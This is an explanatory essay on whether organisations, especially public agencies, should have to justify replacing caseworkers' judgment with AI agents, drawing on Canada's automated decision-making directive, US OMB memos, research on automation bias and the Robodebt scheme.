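# Should deployers have to justify replacing human judgment with AI agents?

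## What would a duty to justify automation require?

Governments and companies use software to make or prepare decisions that staff once made alone, such as who receives a benefit, a loan or a visa. A justification duty requires the deployer to give documented reasons for automating a decision before doing so. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, as distinct from the developer that built it. Canada has had a similar duty since 2019, when the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect for federal departments. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets comparable rules for federal agencies. Deployers are now turning to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own actions and using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Older software supplied a score,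 but an agent can take over a whole job.

A benefits agency might want an AI agent to decide disability claims. At present, a caseworker reads the application and medical records, asks the claimant's doctor for whatever is missing, compares the evidence with the legal definition of disability, and grants or refuses the benefit. The agent would do all of this, then send the letter and start any payment. Such plans already cause concern. In *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, Robles (2026) reported that the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which pays disability compensation to veterans, had given assurances that people would go on processing claims. Democrats in Congress were worried about staffing levels, and one, Nikki Budzinski, said some employees had reported that the department's claims technology was producing incorrect information.

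### Why use it here at all?

The agency's managers have to ask how much harm the agent could do, whether it works well, and why they should hand these claims to an agent at all. People often confuse these questions, but only the last is properly part of a duty to justify automation. A risk assessment would set out what a wrongful refusal does to a claimant, and testing would show how often the agent errs and on whose claims. Even if both are favourable, the agency may have no good reason to go ahead. For example, if claims take eight months because doctors return their forms late, an agent that decides in a minute will barely shorten the wait. There may also be a strong case for a system with real flaws if the present service is bad enough.

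The developer can supply much of the evidence on quality, but it cannot know why a particular office, given its backlog and staff, needs the product. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, accordingly separate the managers who decide to use a system from the developers who build it and the users who produce decisions with it. They assign records of the system's purpose and why the organisation requires it to the managers' stage, which they call commissioning. They would also keep information about the process that the system will replace, along with board minutes and consultancy reports in which people debated the matter.

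Canada's experience shows how a government can regulate risk and quality in detail while barely addressing whether automation is justified. Its main instrument is the algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a structured document, usually a questionnaire, that records a system's purpose, risks and safeguards before use. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a consultation paper by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's policy team, found that departments had to describe their projects and name business drivers such as lower transaction costs, but did not have to show that users' needs made automation necessary. Departments had not always adopted AI to meet a clear need, and Bitar, Hall and Deshaies suspected that they were following fashion instead. A government briefing for 2019–20 had counted more than 300 AI projects, with around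 80% of federal institutions exploring the technology. The secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now includes a part headed "Reasons for automation".

A fair answer has to consider the caseworkers as well as the AI system. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) disputes the idea that AI's arrival is inevitable and collects reasons not to use it, including harm to health and safety, violations of human rights, and predictive tools that deceive people about what the tools can do. It also concedes that human decision-makers can be inconsistent, opaque and unreliable. OMB's 2025 memorandum requires agencies to compare the expected benefit of an AI system with their existing processes, and to document the potential impacts of using it and of not using it. For the benefits agency, then, the fact that caseworkers have always done the work is no better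 an argument than the fact that the technology is ready, because a decision not to automate harms claimants who wait a year for a person to read their files.

A duty to justify automation differs from two similar obligations. One is the duty to explain a single decision to the person affected. Under Canada's directive, a claimant who loses a benefit through a system of moderate or higher impact must receive a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made. The letter might tell her that the agent gave little weight to a specialist's old report. She could use that to appeal, but she would still not know why the agency had used an agent to read her file. The other is the duty to audit a system already in use, which Cobbe and colleagues place in the last stage of the process, investigation. An auditor can establish that the agent refuses too many claims from people with mental illness,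 or that it has become less accurate. Those findings do not settle whether the agency should have bought the agent, but a written justification gives the auditor something to hold the agency to. If the agency promised to halve waiting times and they have not changed, its reason for automating has failed even if the software works as specified.

### What happens when the reasons are bad

At its weakest, a duty to justify automation requires the deployer only to record its reasons. A stronger duty requires those reasons to meet a standard, and the strongest requires the deployer to win approval before starting. The difference shows mainly when the reasons are poor, as they would be if the benefits agency wrote only that its agent will "modernise service delivery".

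A duty to record requires an agency only to write down a reason, so it can deploy the agent even if the reason is weak. Canada's questions about reasons for automation work this way. Bitar and colleagues recommended this form because they thought general criteria for a good reason would be hard to define and apply consistently. They proposed questions for project leads to reflect on and advised against a distinct requirement. Even a weak answer is of some use to the agency's critics, because departments must publish their assessments and a claimants' group or journalist can use the answer to challenge the minister. Bitar and colleagues also expected such statements to help courts judge whether a department had respected people's procedural rights. That help may be modest, because in English administrative law, on which Cobbe and colleagues draw, judges mostly examine how an official reached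 a decision and seldom find it unlawful because of the reasons alone unless those are inadequate.

Under a duty to meet a standard, an inadequate justification is a reason not to use the AI. The clearest example is a rule that the US government has since replaced, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covered AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to support the expected benefit with metrics they could check after deployment, such as lower costs or shorter waits. "Modernise service delivery" would have failed this first requirement. Where agencies could not quantify the benefit, their analysis had to show that AI suited the task better than alternative strategies. They were not to use the AI if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks, or if testing in realistic conditions did not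 confirm the benefits. The 2025 memorandum still requires a comparison with existing processes, and agencies must still discontinue a system that does not comply with its minimum practices. However, its list of those practices no longer tells agencies to stop using AI whose benefits fall short of its risks. Instead, an official signs to accept the risk, which brings the American rule closer to a duty to record.

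Standards also differ in strictness. A deployer might have to show that an agent's benefits outweigh its risks, or that the agent is necessary because nothing less drastic would do. The agency could pass the first test and fail the second if ten more caseworkers would clear the same backlog. The proportionality test, which courts apply to measures that restrict people's rights, includes both.

Under a duty to win approval, an agency can't switch the agent on until somebody with authority agrees, so bad reasons delay it. Canada's directive sorts systems into four impact levels and requires this approval only for the upper two. Before a system goes into production, the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, must approve it at level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it at level IV. Refusing a system at that point does less harm than withdrawing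 it later, because no claimant has yet lost anything and the caseworkers are still in their jobs. But the directive's table of requirements names the approver without giving a test for the reasons, so a deputy head who likes the project could accept a feeble justification. The American rule of 2024 did state a test, but the agency that wanted the system applied it to itself, through an office that had taken no part in the development.

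### From advising to deciding alone

So far the agency has planned to replace its caseworkers' judgment outright, but it could automate less. The software could summarise the medical file and leave the rest to the caseworker, recommend approval or refusal, or decide, with a caseworker reviewing each decision before the letter goes out. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar progression for scheduling a meeting. An assistive system suggests times, a semi-autonomous one drafts the invitation for approval, and a highly autonomous one books the meeting and notifies the user. The most autonomous system monitors people's availability and reschedules within set limits.

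Every arrangement except the last allows human oversight, in which a person reviews an AI system's decisions or can override or stop them. A duty to justify automation can apply even where such oversight remains. Canada's directive covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* interprets this phrase broadly. It includes summaries of a client's information that an officer uses to determine eligibility, and recommendations to approve or deny a benefit, even when the officer makes the final decision. The directive does not cover software that only applies an age limit from a regulation or checks that an applicant has filled in the mandatory fields, because these tasks require no judgment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the definition may also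 cover AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions.

The directive's broad scope addresses a problem with an earlier version, which covered systems used to "recommend or make" a decision. Bitar and colleagues reported that this wording had caused confusion. "Recommend" seemed to set a high bar, so people could conclude that the rules didn't cover tools with a smaller part in the process. Other jurisdictions use different tests. American agencies must ask whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision, regardless of human oversight, so a minor input to a benefits decision can fall outside the rules. European data protection law has special rules for decisions based solely on automated processing, though a ruling that *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists as a landmark counted credit scoring itself as automated decision-making.

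Wherever the line between assisting and replacing human judgment is drawn, an agency can cross it without changing its software. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) relays the warning that people often rubber-stamp an algorithm's output because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. They may also follow the computer's advice so that they bear less responsibility themselves. The tendency to trust such output is called automation bias. Staff cuts make it worse. The view in the title of Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, came from an IT official at the US Agriculture Department, which was trying to "get smarter" about AI with fewer resources. In its guide to agents, the Government of Canada also warns that employees under pressure of work begin to treat recommendations as decisions, and that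 as they practise their core tasks less, they become slower to notice when something is wrong.

The disability agent might start as a recommender, with forty caseworkers checking its output. Two years later there might be only twelve, each approving a recommendation every ninety seconds. On paper, a human would still make each decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes looking at how officials behave. It would treat approving cases faster than anyone could check them, or never overriding the system, as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight. Speed is the more convincing evidence, because nobody reads a medical file in ninety seconds, whereas a caseworker might rarely override an agent because it is rarely wrong.

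Some designs both assist and replace human judgment. An agent might settle the clear claims alone and pass the doubtful ones to a caseworker, and the Canadian guide to agents mentions automatic escalation of borderline files as a possible use. But in this design the agent also determines which claims are clear. If it wrongly classifies a claim based on an unusual illness as an ordinary refusal, the claim never reaches the caseworker who might have understood it. A duty that applied only to full replacement would miss many of these decisions and reward the agency for keeping a nominal reviewer. A duty that also covered assistance would apply to more tools that are trivial, and would need some other way to exclude them.

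### Which decisions are safety-relevant

A duty to justify automation would usually apply only to serious decisions. A decision is safety-relevant when a mistake could harm someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood, and more so when the harm is harder to reverse. This definition is broader than the one engineers use, which concerns physical injury. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the 2025 US memorandum merged the 2024 rules' separate categories of "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI into a single category of high-impact AI. Under the memorandum, agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for adjudicating critical benefits, determining whether someone remains eligible, or detecting fraud.

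Canada sets its impact levels partly by how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed. Level I decisions tend to have brief, reversible effects. Level III effects are ongoing and can be difficult to reverse, and level IV effects are irreversible and perpetual. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, so the level determines how much the benefits agency may automate as well as how much it must document.

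A disability claim is hard to place on such a scale. A refusal can be reversed on appeal and the arrears paid, but by then the claimant may have lost her home or gone without treatment, which the money won't undo. Stopping a payment that someone already lives on can do this damage within weeks. The same agent also sends out hundreds of requests for missing forms, and a mistaken request means only that the claimant has to make a phone call. The agency would owe a serious justification for letting the agent stop payments, but almost none for letting it request forms.

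## Should the burden of proof fall on the deployer?

When the evidence is too thin to settle a dispute, the side with the burden of proof loses. Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI agent to replace caseworkers in deciding whether to stop people's payments, and critics oppose this. If neither side can prove its case, the agent replaces the caseworkers only if the burden falls on the critics. At present it usually does. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object in *Against Predictive Optimization* that civil society has had to show "again and again" that such systems fail to meet their goals. Sometimes the burden falls on the person affected by the decision. Policy Horizons Canada (2025), a foresight unit of the Canadian government, warned that if people must contest inaccurate predictions themselves, those who are already vulnerable may end up worse off and their cases may tie up the courts.

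### Why a human reviewer is not enough

Governments have mostly answered doubts about automated decisions by keeping a person in the process. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend this. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone. Others call for officials to keep discretion over the outcome, or for "meaningful" oversight, which they don't define. Green compared these policies with research on how people behave when a computer advises them, and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies call for.

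Automation bias persists even when people have been trained and explicitly told to check the system. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whose scores supported release, and they are often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score. Explaining the software's output can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Green accepts that better design might help, for example by asking officials for a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's, but he doubts that it would help enough. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong, which is harder than deciding the case unaided.

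Oversight that doesn't work can also do harm, because it makes a bad system easier to adopt and gives its buyers someone to blame. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, their chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the detective, since they had chosen the system.

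Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they may rely on a human reviewer to make it safe. The agency would write a report, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, he would ban outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous testing has shown that the algorithm deserves trust:

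| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people and software are to work together, the agency must also test how well they do so. Green suggests testing this first with laypeople in a laboratory, then with the officials who would use the software, and monitoring it after launch. Under this scheme, the benefits agency could let software request missing forms. Applying the legal definition of disability takes more judgment, for instance about how far chronic pain prevents someone from working, so caseworkers would still decide claims even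 if the agent was reliable. The agent could assist them only to the extent that the tests supported it.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron, on whose work Green draws, gave a reason that does not depend on error rates. People are entitled to know that the state is making a decision about them and to challenge it, and automated systems often deny them both. Citron was also concerned that an American agency, which must normally publish a proposed change to a regulation and take comments, can change what happens to claimants by changing its software. If the disability agent treats any specialist's report older than a year as weak evidence, the agency has in effect adopted a rule that it never announced. A claimant who finds out about the rule can appeal how it was applied to her, but a justification written before deployment would let claimants'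 groups contest the rule itself.

### Presuming against the system

In *From Transparency to Justification*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) observed that policymakers tend to presume that a firm's AI is legal and investigate only when they suspect wrongdoing. They proposed "unlawfulness by default" instead, under which a high-risk system would be illegal until its developer had shown that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They conceded that this might look unworkable when so many firms already use AI, and suggested starting with the largest firms' most troubling practices.

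Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, turned the proposal into a licensing scheme and explained why penalties after the event are a poor substitute. Companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, lawsuits take years, and money cannot make up for some wrongs. People also come to depend on a system while regulators decide what to do. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT in 2023, many users were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but by then either decision would have harmed people. The benefits agency's regulator could face the same problem. Once the agency has cut its caseworkers from forty to twelve, an order to switch off the agent would leave thousands of claims with nobody to decide them.

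However, this proposal places the burden on the developer. That makes sense for accuracy and security, but less sense for appropriateness, since only the deployer knows why it needs the system. A presumption against automation would have to divide the burden, with the developer proving that the product is sound and the deployer proving that it has a good reason to use it in this setting.

Wang and colleagues assign the burden to both. They criticise what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and bases a decision on the prediction. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they picked eight consequential examples. These include COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county choose which families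 to investigate for child maltreatment.

"Against Predictive Optimization" lists seven flaws in basing decisions about people on predictions, and argues that better engineering cannot easily fix any of them. The first is that an accurate prediction may not show what to do. For example, a judge who sets high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. Developers also predict whatever they have data on. A product called ImpactPro was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted their medical costs, which are a poor guide to need when some people struggle to get care. The data may come from a different population, and some events in people's lives are hard to foresee. Accuracy can vary between groups, and people learn to game the measure. Finally, a proper system of appeals uses up much of the staff time that automation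 was supposed to save.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. They infer that the next such system will probably have the same flaws, so anyone who wants to use it should first have to answer 27 questions. Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose similar questions in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, drawing on social science research into whether a measure captures what it is meant to.

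The inference is reasonable, but weaker than the full grid of results suggests. Many of the entries rest on circumstantial evidence, sometimes because the developer disclosed so little. Wang and colleagues also tested systems against their developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A system can fall short of those promises because its seller exaggerated, and still decide better than the officials it replaces. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract of the 2024 journal version they wrote that it fails "on its own terms".

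The argument also does not cover every kind of automation. Wang and colleagues exclude software that applies an existing rule, such as one for welfare eligibility. Their argument would apply to an agent that predicted which claimants would soon be fit for work, but probably not to one that compared medical evidence with the legal definition of disability.

### What Robodebt's paperwork left out

Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm using simple arithmetic. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. From 2015, its system divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that the report was correct. It demanded repayment from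 anyone who could not.

If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, the system would attribute A$1,000 of income to each fortnight, including the thirteen in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and settled with the victims for A$1.2 billion.

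Some officials had the decisive objection in writing before the scheme began. According to the Law Society Journal, the Department of Social Services, a separate department, obtained legal advice in November 2014 that the averaging "did not accord with legislation". In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a written proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

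Robodebt had a written rationale. The proposal gave an aim that few would dispute, recovering money people were not entitled to, and included costings and a checklist that covered the need for new legislation. If asked why it wanted to automate, the department would have had a ready answer.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated how the omission came about, and its findings cast doubt on relying on documents. One general manager had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services by telling its officials that the scheme would not use averaging. But staff had long averaged incomes by hand as a last resort, and two officials who worked on the proposal honestly believed that automating this was no different in principle. Two officials at the Department of Social Services at first thought the law would have to change, but had been persuaded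 otherwise by the time Cabinet's committee met. The ministers on the committee had 51 proposals to consider from the social services portfolio alone, and worked from summaries with "usually scant regard to the attachments".

A duty only to record reasons would probably not have stopped the scheme. The manager could have repeated his falsehood in the new document, his colleagues could have recorded their honest mistake, and the ministers might not have read it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks it "very likely" that, if the officials had obtained competent independent legal advice, the committee would not have approved the scheme without a change in the law, if at all. Its remedy is to attach a formal opinion from an independent lawyer to the proposal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had already recommended that proposals include any legal advice on whether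 they need new legislation, and that departments document the assumptions behind measures of this kind. By February 2026 the government had reported that it had carried out these recommendations.

A more demanding written rationale might still have helped. If the department had been required to describe how staff handled these cases and what the software would do differently, it would have had to state that averaging was changing from a last resort to the default, which was the point in dispute. Publishing the rationale would also have mattered later. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, argues that ministers could keep maintaining that the scheme was legally sound because public servants gave no clear warning. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, after a senior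 official had intentionally misled the investigation. A published account of the method and the legal advice would have made that deception much harder. The scheme lasted until mid-2020 and, according to a later statement by the Australian Government, ended only because the Federal Court had found it unlawful.

### The case against a one-sided burden

Nobody required caseworkers to prove that their judgment was good. Wang and colleagues themselves criticise human judgment as inconsistent, expensive and biased, and say that it does not require an organisation to state its goals even vaguely. Two caseworkers may disagree about the same medical file, so a claimant's benefit can depend on which of them was available, and she will never know that it did.

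Several American legal scholars have built on this objection. Cass Sunstein, in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), stressed that algorithms remove unwanted variation between officials, which is itself a form of unequal treatment. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), argued that critics who call software opaque and prone to bias should look as hard at human decision-making, which is often both. Orly Lobel, in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), complained that lawmakers dwell on the risks of AI and fail to compare it with the status quo. None of these scholars held that every algorithm is an improvement, but they objected to a rule that examines the algorithm without also examining the human judgment it would replace.

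*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is the source of this camp's best-known numbers. American judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial partly by predicting what the defendant will do. The researchers trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. It could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Crime in this study chiefly meant failing to appear in court. The algorithm was simple by today's standards, and no judge used it.

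Wang and colleagues reply that decisions like this are rarely just predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues had earlier given the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which depends only on the chance of rain because carrying it does not affect the weather. They thought many policy problems were similar. Wang and colleagues say they have found no such problems. A court could send a defendant reminders or help him get to the hearing, but an algorithm that only ranks people by risk leaves out these options. This is a good reason to doubt that the simulated gains would all have materialised, but not to prefer the judges, who were making the same kind of prediction less well.

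The objection is more pressing where a better system would protect people from harm. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) describe a randomised trial in an American county's child protection service, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could choose to consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The workers still made the final decision.

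The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose cases came with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The result is uncertain, because a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time if the tool had no effect. A broader index of harm, based on several kinds of hospital visit, also fell. Grimon and Mills registered their plans in advance, but the trial was part of a research programme that one of the tool's developers co-leads.

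The group without the tool provides rare evidence of how people decide on their own. These workers investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children, even when the algorithm rated the risk the same. With the tool, workers investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. The sample included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this change is uncertain.

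If the injury estimate is right, the tool prevented about 34 admissions for every thousand children. A county that spends a year writing a justification before it switches on such a tool forgoes that benefit, and no one will know which children it would have helped. Oregon dropped a tool modelled on the Allegheny one in 2022, after the Allegheny tool was criticised. Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence of the flaws, while Grimon and Mills cite it as an example of fears about bias holding back tools that need evaluation. Both may be right, since Oregon's tool might have been biased and still have done less harm than Oregon's staff working alone. The state would have had to measure the harm with and without the tool to find out.

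A burden of proof need not cause all of this delay. The county got its evidence by trying the tool on some families and not on others, and a sensible rule would let deployers meet the burden by running a limited trial. If the rule required proof of benefit before any use, no agency could ever produce that proof.

### People, software or both

The trial is also relevant to Green's argument that people make poor overseers, because the workers seem to have contributed judgment of their own. They didn't simply investigate the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to family structure and recent changes at home. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. Workers also had information that the algorithm lacked, especially what the caller had just reported.

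Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone. Their evidence for this is weaker than for the tool, because the law barred them from letting the algorithm decide. They estimated what would have happened if it had selected the 30% of children with the highest scores, making assumptions in its favour. The combination came out ahead under realistic assumptions, but the difference was within the margin of error. The algorithm was also a fairly simple statistical model that used only past child welfare records, so the comparison is weak evidence about a modern agent that reads the whole file.

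However, a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This helps reconcile Green with the child protection trial, where social workers had information of their own to contribute. A caseworker who checks a disability agent's recommendation may have only the file the agent has already read, and less time to read it.

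The agency also has to compare at least three arrangements: caseworkers alone, the agent alone, and caseworkers assisted by the agent. Showing that the agent outperforms caseworkers does not justify full automation, since caseworkers with the agent's help might do better than either alone. Keeping caseworkers in the process is not necessarily the cautious choice either, as they might override good decisions and approve bad ones. Evidence from other services cannot establish which arrangement is best for this agency.

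### A duty on both sides

One way to meet the objection about the status quo is to make the agency justify whichever decision-maker it chooses. It would need the same kinds of evidence whether it wanted an agent to decide disability claims or caseworkers to go on deciding them. OMB went a little way towards this in its 2025 memorandum by asking agencies to document the effects of not using a system. A full version would need a human baseline, meaning the measured accuracy, speed, cost and fairness of the people whose decisions the AI system would replace. The agency could give the same fifty files to several caseworkers to see how often they agreed, and count how many refusals were overturned on appeal.

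A symmetrical duty would have helped in both cases above. The child protection service would have had to explain why its staff investigated Black children so much more often at the same level of risk. The Australian department would have had to defend both the averaging its staff already did by hand and the automated version. If the manual averaging was also doubtful, a duty that applied only to new software would not have covered it.

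But symmetry is hard to achieve. No agency can write a defence of every human job every year, so something has to trigger the duty. A credible test of an alternative on similar cases would be a better trigger than a vendor's brochure, which would let companies make public bodies justify their staff on demand. Agencies could also rig the comparison by leaving caseworkers so short of time and training that almost any software beats them. The fair comparison is with the human service that the same money could buy. Green makes the related point that rejecting an algorithm does not oblige an agency to leave things as they are. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives that are neither expert judgment nor machine learning, such as simple published criteria, or a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard.

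Even a well-designed symmetrical duty does not settle who should lose when both sides give reasons and neither is convincing. The sensible default depends on which mistake is easier to undo. A county that gives its social workers a risk score can withdraw it next month, but it cannot undo an injury to a child that the score might have helped prevent, so its burden of proof should be light. An agency that gives an AI agent the power to stop payments and lets its caseworkers go should have to prove its case, because a mistake could leave people without money before anyone notices, and the old service would take a long time to rebuild.

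The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Wang and colleagues demand less justification when little is at stake, when people can go elsewhere, or when the system distributes opportunities rather than burdens. They even allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative, including having no system, would fail to fix the flaws or would do other serious harm. That concession makes the human baseline relevant again. The camps still disagree about who has to produce that baseline, and the deployer is the obvious candidate because it has the files and the staff.

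### What better AI would change

Much of the case for the duty rests on software being inaccurate, and that part weakens as AI improves. Green wrote in 2022 that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to novel circumstances. An agent built on a modern language model can read a claimant's letter and respond to a difficulty that no programmer foresaw. Errors that come from crude categories or missing documents should become rarer too. Some of the limits will remain, because even a very intelligent agent cannot find future events, such as an accident or a job loss, in a person's file. Somebody will also still have to check how accurate the software is, because sellers exaggerate. The maker of a sepsis prediction tool adopted by hospitals claimed a score of at least 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than chance, but a later study found 0.63. Still, if the only reason for the duty were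 that AI makes more mistakes than people, the duty would eventually become unnecessary, at least for tasks where AI no longer did.

More accurate AI does not settle whether an agency has the authority to use it. Parliament may have given a decision to a particular official on particular terms, and an agency cannot change those terms by buying a better product. Robodebt would have done less harm with more accurate estimates of people's earnings, but the department would still have needed a legal basis for its method. Legislation can provide that basis, and an agency that has it can meet this part of the burden of proof in a paragraph.

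Accountability is similar, because somebody has to answer for a wrongful refusal, however rare. Green expects a written justification to help, because it shifts the question from whether a junior official should have caught the error to whether the agency should have adopted the system. A department head who has signed a justification for using an agent will find it harder to blame the caseworker who had ninety seconds to check its work.

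Scale matters too, because a single agent can repeat the same error in every case. Forty caseworkers who misunderstand a rare illness will misunderstand it in different ways, so a claimant whom one of them refuses may succeed with another. An agent that misunderstands it will refuse everyone with that illness, even if they apply again. Greater accuracy makes such errors less frequent, but each one still affects everyone in the same position, and people may be slower to suspect it. Human errors can be correlated too, as the treatment of Black children in the child protection trial suggests. Still, few groups of officials could have made the same mistake about hundreds of thousands of people as consistently as Robodebt did.

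One argument for the duty becomes stronger as AI improves. With a better agent, caseworkers will decide fewer claims themselves and be less able to tell when it has gone wrong. In experiments described in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and that reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the system later gave incorrect guidance. After three years with an agent that has been right, an agency may have nobody left who could take over if the law changes or the vendor withdraws the product. The agency should therefore have to show how it would go back to human decisions, and it should need stronger reasons for letting its last ten caseworkers go than for giving the agent its first hundred claims.

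## What must public bodies write down before automating a decision?

The AIA's questions about reasons for automation came from the review by Bitar and colleagues, who found that Canada's directive "does not ask users to explain their decision" to use AI. Their model was the federal privacy commissioner's advice that a COVID-19 contact-tracing app had to be necessary for a specific purpose, tailored to that purpose and likely to work. If the government had made those conditions a rule, someone could have rejected an unnecessary system. Instead, it followed the review's recommendation and added questions to the AIA. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the chief information officer announced the amendments that followed the review.

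The Government of Canada says the directive covers about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding law, and the armed forces are exempt because they do not count as a department under the Financial Administration Act. The directive also applies to pilots whose output affects real clients. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a government-wide review board for an exception, and must explain in writing why it cannot comply.

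### Twelve questions about reasons

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the "Reasons for automation" section. A team first ticks its motives, which can include reducing a backlog, improving decisions, lowering costs, or doing work that people could not finish in a reasonable time. Another option, "Use innovative approaches", is close to the fashion-following that worried Bitar and colleagues. The team then describes what clients need, how it found this out, how effective the system will be, and how it will limit the system to those needs.

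The next questions require the team to give its current service standards or targets, how well it meets them, and how the system will change its performance. An honest answer from the benefits agency would show that late medical forms cause most of the wait. But the agency chooses the indicators, so it could report waiting times and leave out how often its caseworkers wrongly refuse claims. The answers would then not give a full baseline of human performance.

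Two other questions require less justification than they appear to. The team must say whether it has considered alternatives without automation, but it must explain why it preferred to automate only if it answers yes. The form also asks what would happen without the system. The options are that the department could not deliver the service at all, could not deliver it on time, would face excessive costs, would deliver lower quality, or would miss its targets. A team that expected no serious consequence would have to write that under "Other".

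Public Services and Procurement Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, for example, describes an AI assistant for the staff who correct public servants' pay. A faulty payroll system called Phoenix had created a backlog of thousands of cases, and the assistant would start with cases of one type that were more than a year old. It would gather the facts, compare them with the pay rules and recommend what to do.

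Some of the answers are good. The department had consulted its pay staff since October 2023 and learned that they spent much of their time looking up information by hand. In early use, the assistant cut the time they spent on each case by an average of 22%. The need is specific and the saving was measured, so an auditor could later check whether it lasted.

Its answer on alternatives is weaker. The department ticked yes and explained that manual work was not keeping up with the number of cases, but nobody had to name an alternative or estimate its cost. The explanation shows that the present service was inadequate, but it doesn't show that AI was a better remedy than hiring more staff or simplifying the pay rules.

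The department completed an earlier version of the questionnaire, which let it mention performance targets but did not ask separately for current performance. The 2025 version asks separately for current performance and whether clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees have complained about the existing service. A department must therefore now address the faults of the human process as well as the risks of the new one.

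### Which answers carry points

The pay assistant's assessment shows points beside the answers that count towards its risk score. The department's prediction that the system would be "very effective" added zero points, as did its answer that it had considered alternatives. Both questions were scored, so a less favourable answer to either would presumably have raised the total. The motives, the description of clients' needs and the consequence of not deploying were not scored.

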